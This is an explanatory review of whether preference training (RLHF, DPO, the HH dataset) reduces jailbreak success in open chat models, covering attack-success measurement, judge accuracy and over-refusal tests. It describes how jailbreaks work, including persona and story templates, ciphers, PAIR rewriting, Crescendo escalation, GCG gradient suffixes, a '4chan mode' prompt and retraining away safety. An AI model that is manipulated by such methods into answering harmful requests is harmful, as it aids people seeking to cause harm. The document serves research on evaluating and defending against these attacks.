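# Whether helpfulness and harmlessness preference training reduces jailbreak success in open chat models

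## What preference training and jailbreaks are

An open chat model is a conversational language model whose weights anyone can download. Most developers put such a model through preference training before releasing it. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the weights to make answers like the better one more likely. "Better" can mean more helpful, less harmful, or a mix of the two. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly.

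People disagree about whether preference training reduces jailbreak success partly because the same model can refuse most plain harmful requests and still answer many of them under attack. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) put 70 harmful questions to 59 small open chat models, first as plain requests and then through eleven attacks. Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 10% of the plain requests. It gave harmful answers to 60% under an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. Both figures are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered harmfully. The judge may be a person, a word list or a classifier.

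Some researchers think more and better preference data would close a gap like this. Others think the training teaches a model little more than how to recognize harmful requests in their usual wording. Some also suspect that helpfulness training makes jailbreaks easier, since a model that follows prompts more closely will also follow jailbreak prompts more closely.

### From pretrained model to chat model

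*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) mentions planning a bank robbery as an example of a harmful goal. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Asked for help planning a robbery, it may respond with a plan, a list of similar questions or a page of crime fiction, depending on what usually follows such a request in its training data. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports results for OLMo 3, an open model family with a published training recipe. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests. The other 61% may include rambling or irrelevant answers as well as refusals, since both count as safe.

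Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer supplies example conversations, and the model learns to imitate the answers. If the examples include refusals, the model begins to refuse the robbery request before preference training starts. Many refusals in open models probably start during SFT. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tülu 3, an open training recipe, puts its safety data into SFT, and that those data include jailbreaks collected from real-world use.

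Next, the SFT model writes two answers to the robbery request to form a preference pair. Suppose one declines and the other sets out a plan. In harmlessness preference training, the labeller is told to prefer the less harmful answer, and so marks the refusal as chosen and the plan as rejected. The same pair might well be marked the other way round in helpfulness preference training, where the labeller is told to prefer the more useful answer without considering harm.

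The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, so that the scores reproduce the labellers' choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters: a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. The chat model then trains to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

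$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, and y is an answer written by the model in training. That model has weights θ and gives answer y the probability π_θ(y|x). The reward model, with weights φ, scores the answer as r_φ(x,y), and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is a frozen earlier version, normally the SFT model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the reference model. The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes movement more heavily. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers that the reward model no longer scores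 accurately, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

Rafailov and colleagues derive that the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the SFT model refuses the robbery request 60% of the time and supplies a plan the other 40%, the reward model scores the refusal one point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds of refusal rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, so the model now refuses 92% of the time. If the same request is placed inside a film script and the reward model scores the refusal and the plan equally there, the odds stay where SFT left them. Nothing in the objective carries a refusal over from one wording to another, so any carry-over has to come from how the two networks generalise. Most of the dispute is about how far they do.

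Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that the reward becomes a function of the model's own probabilities, and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry formula. The rescaling term, which nobody can compute cheaply, is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels. What remains is a loss to minimise over the pairs:

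$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The chosen answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and E is now the average over the preference pairs. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can be read as a probability. The shift s(y) compares how likely an answer is under the model in training with how likely it was under the reference model, and β controls how much the difference between the two shifts counts. When training starts, both shifts are 0 and the formula gives the chosen answer a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

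DPO takes less compute than RLHF because it doesn't require a reward model or new answers generated during training, and developers of large open models, such as Meta with Llama 3, have adopted it. Its loss depends on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, not on how likely a refusal is in itself. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider this a weakness for safety training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, so their results don't show whether it reduces jailbreak success.

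### How Anthropic collected the HH dataset

Neither formula mentions harm, so a model learns about harm at this stage only from the pairs. Much open research takes these pairs from the HH dataset (for Helpful and Harmless, also called HH-RLHF), which the AI company Anthropic collected for the work by Bai and colleagues and then published. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an audit, counts more than 200 models that developers had trained on the dataset by 2024. It also questions the quality of many chosen answers in the harmless part.

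Crowdworkers produced the data in two separate tasks. In the helpful task, they asked a language model for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question or editing a document. After each message, they saw two possible replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. In the harmless task, they tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help with a crime or toxic language. They again saw two replies, but were told to pick the more *harmful* one. Harmlessness preference training reverses this label and treats the reply the worker passed over as the preferred answer.

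Asking workers to choose the worse reply let them pursue a successful trick to its end. It also made conversations in the harmlessness data tend to get worse as they went on, while those in the helpfulness data tended to improve. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this difference made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to ask for the better reply when collecting harmlessness data.

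Workers received no definition of harm and relied on their own intuition. Their writing was spot-checked, but they were not filtered by how often they agreed with anyone else's choices. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and most of the rest came from the freelancing site Upwork. A comparison entered the dataset only if the worker expressed a preference stronger than the weakest available option.

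The share of harmless comparisons fell with each batch. The first batch had 44,000 helpful comparisons and 42,000 harmless ones. The second had 52,000 and 2,000, and for this batch a preference model picked the best of several candidate replies (usually 16) before workers saw them. The last batch came from models that Anthropic was retraining roughly every week, and it had 22,000 helpful comparisons and no harmless ones. In total, 118,000 comparisons are helpful and 44,000 are harmless, so the helpful part makes up about 73% of the dataset, the share that Chehbouni and colleagues also report. A developer who uses the whole dataset for preference training is therefore training mostly for helpfulness.

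*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the company trained two kinds of model from these data, one on the helpful part alone and one on both parts. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only models far easier to push into harmful behavior, which is evidence that the harmless pairs have an effect. However, both kinds of model were preference-trained, and the crowdworkers tested them in conversation before most of today's attacks existed.

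### Kinds of jailbreak

*SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a jailbreak as transforming a harmful request that the model would refuse into another prompt. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the *original* request, so the judge sees that request and the response but not the transformed prompt. The survey catalogues 34 attacks, none older than 2023, and sorts them into seven types by mechanism. For a question about training, sorting them by what the attacker needs is more useful.

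The easiest attack uses only a fixed template, a block of text with a gap for the request. The text may assign the model a persona that has no rules, or wrap the request in a story or computer code. Translating the request into a language that is rare in the safety data, or putting it into a simple cipher, is a similar attack, because anyone can copy the method and apply it to any request. Templates worked very well in 2023. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives success rates from 64.8% to 89.0% on five chat models, for prompts that Shen and colleagues had gathered. Many later models resist templates much better. Wang and colleagues measured 3.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 7.4% for Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, but 71.7% for SmolLM-1.7B. The prompts and judges probably differed between the two sets of results, so the comparison over time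 is rough.

An attacker can use a second language model to disguise the request. In PAP, the second model rephrases the request once to make it more persuasive. In PAIR, the second model reads each refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Wang and colleagues found PAIR to be the most effective attack overall. Other attacks need no second model and instead use a program that repeatedly makes small changes to the prompt's spelling or layout until one version works.

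Some attacks take several turns of conversation. Crescendo, the best known, starts with harmless messages on a related subject and moves towards the harmful request in small steps, so that each message seems only slightly different from the last.

The remaining kind of attack needs the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Only someone who has the model's weights can compute them. The standard example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) after the request. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how GCG uses the gradients to find promising replacements at each position in the string, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. The aim is to make the model begin its answer with words of agreement. The finished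 string usually looks like gibberish to people, and it can also work on closed models whose gradients the attacker never saw. Other methods require the probabilities the model assigns to each next token. These need more access than text-only attacks but less than GCG.

Yi and colleagues also count retraining the model on harmful examples as a jailbreak. This works with little data and computing time. One team they cite needed only 100 examples and an hour on a single graphics processor. Xu and colleagues leave it out because it tests whether protection survives a change to the model's weights rather than whether the model can recognise a trick.

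The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for four models, as the percentage of 70 requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Plain request | Fixed templates | Rewriting model (PAIR) | Several turns (Crescendo) | Gradients (GCG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 10.0 | 18.0 | 60.0 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 21.4 | 7.4 | 65.7 | 47.1 | 42.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat | 75.7 | 59.1 | 84.3 | 45.7 | 68.6 |
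| MobiLlama-0.5B-Chat | 52.9 | 2.3 | 37.1 | 1.4 | 44.3 |

Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 refuse most plain requests but comply under any attack that searches for a weakness. Llama 3.2 refuses requests in fixed templates more often than plain ones, perhaps because the templates are now easier to recognise than the requests inside them. StableLM 2 already answers most plain requests, so disguising them makes little difference. MobiLlama appears almost immune to Crescendo, even though it answers half of the plain requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to very small models being unable to follow a long conversation and producing irrelevant replies. A low attack success rate is evidence of safety training only if the model is capable of following the attack.

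### Why researchers use open models for this question

With a closed model an outsider sees only the finished product. Some open developers publish the weights from every stage, and then anyone can measure what a stage changed. Latif and colleagues did this with twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints. Along the branch that leads to the ordinary chat version, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench went from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 3.0% after SFT, and ended at 3.9% after DPO and a round of reinforcement learning. A comparison of the first checkpoint with the last would have credited the whole improvement to the pipeline in general, when SFT accounts for all of it. (These are harmful requests in their original wording, so the figures do not settle anything about jailbreaks.)

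Chang and colleagues took 75 pretrained models of one billion parameters, gave each the same SFT and DPO twice with the examples in a different order, and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse. Two copies from one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for two pretraining runs on the same data. A model's average failure rate was also typically 3.4 percentage points away from the average for models pretrained on the same data. Whether this holds for larger models is unknown, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences between two released models that differ in both pretraining and preference training. It is safer to compare models that start from the same pretrained weights. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) does the reverse, applying identical SFT and DPO to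 branches of a single pretraining run, so that any remaining difference must come from the pretraining.

The other, practical reason is that the developer of an open model cannot make anyone run a filter. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. An open model's developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Latif and colleagues assume that users will not run it. Wang and colleagues add that phones and other small devices often lack the computing power for a strong filter, and that nobody can trace misuse on an offline machine. Any protection an open model has must therefore be in its weights, where SFT and preference training put it. The attacker also has the weights, so gradient attacks are always available.

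### Plain requests, known jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

When a study reports that training made a model "safer", it may have tested any of three things, and they come apart in practice.

Refusal of plain requests is the easiest to test and achieve. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2% for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, and 63.8% for TinyLlama 1.1B across five sets of plain harmful requests. Further training has almost no room to improve a model that starts at 1.2% on this test.

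Resistance to known jailbreaks means resistance to prompts that were already in circulation, usually fixed templates. These prompts, or close variants, may be in the training data. Chang and colleagues had to remove benchmark prompts from their test because Tülu 3's safety data overlapped with them. Unless researchers test on a type of attack that was kept out of training (a held-out attack), a good result may show only that the model was trained on these or similar prompts.

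Resistance to adaptive attacks is the hardest to achieve. An adaptive attack, such as PAIR, Crescendo or GCG, changes its prompt in response to the model under test, searching for that model's particular weaknesses. Results from Chang and colleagues suggest how much a fixed list of prompts can miss. They ranked 91 templates by how well each worked on a given model. On a model from another pretraining run, with the same data and safety training, the best template ranked first again in only 27% of cases. Someone who tests the second model with only the first model's best template will usually underestimate what an attacker could do by trying the other 90.

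## How attack success is measured

A researcher who tries 91 templates on a request can count every template that works, or count the request once if any of them works. The two counts can differ by a factor of ten on the same data. Changing the judge can change the result nearly as much. A claim that preference training lowered a model's attack success rate is therefore hard to assess without knowing the counting method and the judge.

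### Attempts, requests and rises

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give the usual definition. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests with a fixed procedure for testing models on them. For one harmful request y, an attack g that produces N prompts, and a model f, the rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here x_i is one of the prompts, f_T(x_i) is the model's answer, cut off after T tokens, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful answer to y and 0 otherwise. The average over all requests is the mean ASR over attempts. Any-attempt success is the share of requests for which at least one of the N prompts produced a harmful answer.

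Suppose a researcher tries 100 harmful requests with each of ten fixed templates, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Thirty of the requests succeed with exactly one template each, and the other 70 never succeed. The mean ASR is 3%, because 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, but any-attempt success is 30%, because 30 of the 100 requests succeeded at least once. Mean ASR is the better measure for an attacker who picks one template at random and gives up if it fails, and any-attempt success is better for one who tries all ten, which takes very little effort with an open chat model on one's own computer.

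Any-attempt success can only rise as attempts are added, so it means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 98%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier paper's comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The earlier paper reported 89% success for an attack that only varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for the gradient attack GCG, but the first attack kept the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried plain requests with no attack. They drew 50 answers to each of 160 requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature (a setting that makes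 the wording more random), and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single answer to each plain request and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent power may have come from having about 50 tries.

Some papers report the rise in attack success, which is the ASR with the attack minus the ASR without it, in percentage points. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) use this measure in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* to test GCG strings on 13 open models, but they set negative values to zero, which hides cases where an attack lowers the ASR. For example, Llama 3.2 1B refused requests in fixed templates more often than plain ones, but it would get the same zero as a model on which the templates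 had no effect.

The rise also doesn't show how high the rates are. Suppose harmlessness preference training lowers the share of harmful requests a model answers from 20% to 2% when they are asked plainly, and from 45% to 25% under attack. The rise barely changes, from 25 points to 23, so by that measure the training did almost nothing about jailbreaks, even though it cut the ASR under attack by nearly half. Both descriptions are correct, and some of the disagreement over preference training is about which one matters.

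A small rise in ASR can also occur because a model had no protection to lose. Under PAIR, ASR rose 8.6 points for StableLM 2, which already answered most plain requests, and 50 points for Qwen2. Ranked by the rise alone, StableLM 2 would look much safer. Researchers should report ASR both with and without the attack.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The oldest automatic method searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It is free to run and catches most outright refusals, but it counts gibberish, changes of subject and enthusiastic replies with no information as successes.

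Safety classifiers are language models trained to label text. Llama Guard, the best known, labels an answer as safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier, a retrained Llama 2 13B, decides only whether the answer does what the original request asked. Mazeika and colleagues don't count a harmful answer to some other request as a success, or a vague or very short answer. They do count a clear attempt, even if the code in it has errors. Wang and colleagues used this classifier in their tests of 59 small models. Other researchers ask a general model such as GPT-4 to rate answers according to written instructions.

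Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a grade. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

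where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that isn't a refusal, with 2 out of 5 for specificity and 4 out of 5 for being convincing, gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. A refusal gets 0, and so does a willing answer with nothing useful in it. An average StrongREJECT score of 0.3 is thus not the same thing as an ASR of 30%. It could come from 30 perfect answers in 100 or from 60 mediocre ones.

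The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT were designed to measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's attempt to comply as a success because they want to separate its willingness from its ability. Souly and colleagues want to measure how much help the attacker gets, and they found that a willing model can give little help. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its safety training, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. The HarmBench standard is better for testing whether preference training makes a model refuse, while StrongREJECT is better for estimating the harm that follows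 when the model doesn't refuse.

### How well judges agree with people

Souly and colleagues had five people label each of 1,361 answers and compared automated judges with the median label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a word list overstated harm by 0.48 on average, the HarmBench classifier by 0.013 and the StrongREJECT grader by 0.012. The word list's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it placed highest tended to be those that people found weakest. The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT both had correlations above 0.8.

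Other comparisons use a simpler measure, which is how often the judge agrees with people. *JailbreakBench* (2024) tested six judges on 300 labelled examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) each took the majority vote of three expert labellers, and the second paper did so on 100 answers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports two sets of agreement figures, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also covers newer judges. The table gives agreement in percent.

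| Study | Word list | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | HarmBench classifier | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 69.9 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 93.2 | |
| *JailbreakBench* | 56.0 | 72.0 | | 78.3 | |
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | about 80 | about 80 | 88 | | |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 62.0 | | 92.0 | | |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | | | 81.4 and 84.7 | 82.0 and 90.0 | |
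| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | | | | 88.3 | 89.5 |

Agreement depends on the set of answers as well as the judge. The HarmBench classifier's agreement was highest on its own developers' validation set and fell to 78.3% on another group's set. The word list's agreement ranges from 56% to about 80%, probably because the sets differ in how many answers are neither refusals nor harmful, which are the answers a word list gets wrong.

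A judge that usually agrees with people can also make mostly one kind of error. On a set of answers that excluded refusals, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* reports 85.5% agreement between the JailbreakBench judge and people, but more than a third of the answers the judge marked as harmful were harmless according to people. The evidence on Llama Guard conflicts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adopts it because it raised the fewest false alarms of the judges tested there, whereas *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, finds that it marks many harmless answers as unsafe. The two papers may have used different versions of Llama Guard. *MultiBreak* also reports that two newer judges differed by about 30% in the ASR they gave for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

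*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of judges, based on 6,642 human labels covering four open models, plain requests and four kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%, the HarmBench classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests. Averaging several judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. However, people labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, so outright refusals, which every judge handles well, were mostly missing. The audit therefore shows that judges are poor at separating real successes from false ones among flagged answers, but not that they are near chance on all answers.

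That weakness matters most for attacks with many attempts, since each attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the spelling of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the audit. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks as usually reported, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Judge errors may also account for some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from 50 plain attempts.

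### What judge error does to a before-and-after comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage. Let α be the true ASR, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. With one answer per request, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

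In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, a word list and a GPT-4 judge each caught 86.8% of harmful answers, but the word list wrongly flagged 53.2% of harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. Suppose preference training halves a model's true ASR, from 20% to 10%. With the word list, the measured ASR would fall from about 60% to 57%, which most readers would dismiss as noise. With GPT-4, it would fall from about 21% to 13%. If a judge's error rates are the same before and after training, the measured fall is the true fall multiplied by TPR − FPR, so a real benefit looks smaller than it is.

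If the judge's error rates change with training, the bias can go in either direction. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true ASR of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. Yet the expected ASR is 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Preference training could plausibly cause this, since it alters the style of answers as well as their content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a model's output could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A training stage that made harmful answers more polite and better organised could therefore lower the measured ASR without making the model safer. Researchers could check for this by having people label a sample of answers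 from each stage, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

### The requests

AdvBench, the set of 520 requests published with GCG, was written by a language model and is repetitive. Souly and colleagues count 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it. Since a model that has learned to refuse one will probably refuse the rest, the set contains fewer independent tests than its size suggests. Meade and colleagues avoid this by using a subset of 50 more varied requests, though they used only 25 of them to optimise the attack strings.

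Some requests in these sets aren't harmful. The 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues reused include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the set's political category, they judge that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly acceptable. This may partly explain why Llama 2 7B Chat scored 31% on plain requests in this set, while *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* reports an average of 1.2% for Llama 2 7B on five other sets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* suggests that some JailbreakBench requests may no longer break current policies either, which would raise the ASR of newer models that rightly answer them.

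The later benchmarks address this in different ways. HarmBench has 400 text requests and 110 that include an image, and its developers removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. One hundred of the text requests come with a passage of background that makes them specific. In a small test, a researcher using Google found the requested information within ten minutes for half of a sample of AdvBench requests, but for none of the HarmBench requests with background. Models answered those HarmBench requests more often than the others, so an ASR on short, generic requests may understate how vulnerable models are to the requests that matter. StrongREJECT has 313 requests with answers that a person can verify. SORRY-Bench, which Latif and colleagues used on OLMo 3, also includes versions of its requests rewritten in 20 ways, according to Wang and colleagues. These rewrites are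 fixed in advance, so they test only known disguises.

### Settings and attack budget

The ASR also depends on the length of the answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens a model generated could move the ASR by up to 30% when a word list was used to judge success, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Meade and colleagues stopped at 64, which is often only the opening of an answer. Many studies, including these two, use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but it gives only one answer per prompt and misses harmful answers that appear only occasionally.

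A chat model expects its input in a particular template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. It may also get a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Small deviations in either can change what the model does. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of testing tools for open models, corrects template and token errors in earlier software. On some models, these corrections raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 28% with the same weights, requests and attack. *AdversariaLLM* also reports that generating several answers at once with standard code often changes the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of answers matched those the model gave one at a time, compared with 71% after a correction. These software differences alone could explain a gap of a few points between two papers.

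Attack budget is harder to standardise, because attacks divide it differently between building prompts and sampling answers. GCG takes about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor to build a single prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model, and then needs only one answer. Best-of-N uses almost no computation to build prompts but samples thousands of answers. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records queries, time and computation separately for finding a prompt and for sampling answers. If preference training means an attacker needs ten times the budget to reach the same ASR, a study that reports ASR only at a very large budget will miss that benefit, while one that tests only small budgets may wrongly conclude that the model is immune.

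Published attack success rates (ASRs) are seldom comparable because researchers measure them in so many ways. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers. Common benchmarks have since helped, but in 2026 Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often leave unclear how they computed the ASR and often omit the calculation from their code. They argue that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately. ASRs from different papers rarely meet either condition. Comparing two training stages within one study, with the same requests, judge, settings and budget, gives much stronger evidence, although the judge's error rates may still differ between the stages.

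### When a low rate does not mean a safe model

A model can have a low ASR because it can't follow the attack, as with MobiLlama under Crescendo. Weak models also produce looping or garbled text that an automatic judge may misjudge. Wang and colleagues therefore measured repetition, vocabulary and fluency alongside ASR, and found that models in the TinyLlama family sometimes repeated one harmful sentence over and over.

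A model can also get a low ASR by refusing nearly everything. If it refuses every request, its ASR is 0% under any attack, but nobody would want to use it. Over-refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *AdversariaLLM* describes XSTest as a set of 250 handwritten requests of this kind, and the hard version of OR-Bench as 1,000 automatically generated ones that even leading models are likely to refuse. Both tests are deliberately difficult, so a 20% refusal rate on either doesn't mean that the model refuses 20% of ordinary requests.

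Many safety studies still leave out over-refusal tests, and neither the HarmBench nor the StrongREJECT software includes one. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both harmful answers on three sets of requests and refusals on the safe part of XSTest and on a set of more natural harmless requests. Attack success and over-refusal should be measured with the same system prompt. *AdversariaLLM* warns that a model may be robust but overcautious with the system prompt used in its training, and less robust but also less overcautious with another. Measuring attacks with the first prompt and over-refusal with the second would combine the better result from each, and so overstate how well the model performs with either.

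XSTest and OR-Bench don't show whether a model refuses jailbreak templates regardless of the request inside. Putting harmless requests in the same templates would test this. If the model refuses those too, it has learned to recognise the template, but if it tries to answer and produces nonsense, it is too weak to handle requests in that form. Souly and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-4o with multiple-choice exam questions, though they aimed to measure how much jailbreaks damage a model's abilities. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower its exam score the most.

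## The case that preference training for safety makes jailbreaks harder

Supporters of this view think comparing a good answer with a bad one teaches a model something that copying refusals can't. In SFT, a safety example raises the probability of one refusal to one prompt. The harmful answer the model would otherwise have given isn't in the data, so its probability falls only as a side effect. A preference pair contains both answers. If the prompt is a jailbreak and the rejected answer is one the model really gave, training lowers the probability of the answer the attacker wanted. RLHF can also use new hostile prompts without anyone writing a good answer to each, because a reward model can score the answers.

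*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open models, says only that RLHF "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts", and doesn't compare RLHF with an equal amount of extra SFT. Later researchers attacked open models directly and found the preference-trained ones much harder to jailbreak, though most of these comparisons were between models that also differed in other ways.

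### Early evidence from Anthropic and Meta

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of chat model, each at three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke the models into harmful replies, and they made 38,961 attempts. Two kinds of model had no preference training and relied on example conversations of how an assistant behaves. Rejection-sampling models generated 16 answers to each message and showed the worker only the two that a preference model scored as least harmful. RLHF models were trained to score well on the same preference model.

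The RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, as measured by the preference model's scores, while the other kinds did not. The largest RLHF model did as well as rejection sampling, which was the hardest to break at every size but tended to give evasive answers. However, the RLHF models had been trained to maximise the same score that was used to test them. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size, and those ratings were unreliable. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on how well each attack had worked was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

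Anthropic's staff also found attacks that the crowdworkers had missed. For example, the RLHF model produced offensive text when asked to enter "4chan mode". The study's better evidence for preference data comes from rejection sampling, which leaves the model unchanged and only selects which answers reach the user. The preference model was trained on attacks against one model, but its scores still helped when workers made new attacks on others.

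Meta's safety training for Llama 2 had three stages. In the first, SFT, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, using tricks such as role play, misspelling and metaphor, and then wrote the safe answers the model should give. After a few thousand of these examples, Meta switched to RLHF because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'. Annotators still wrote hostile prompts, but now they picked the safest of several model answers, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on their choices. In the last stage, context distillation, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction. Meta used an answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the model's original answer.

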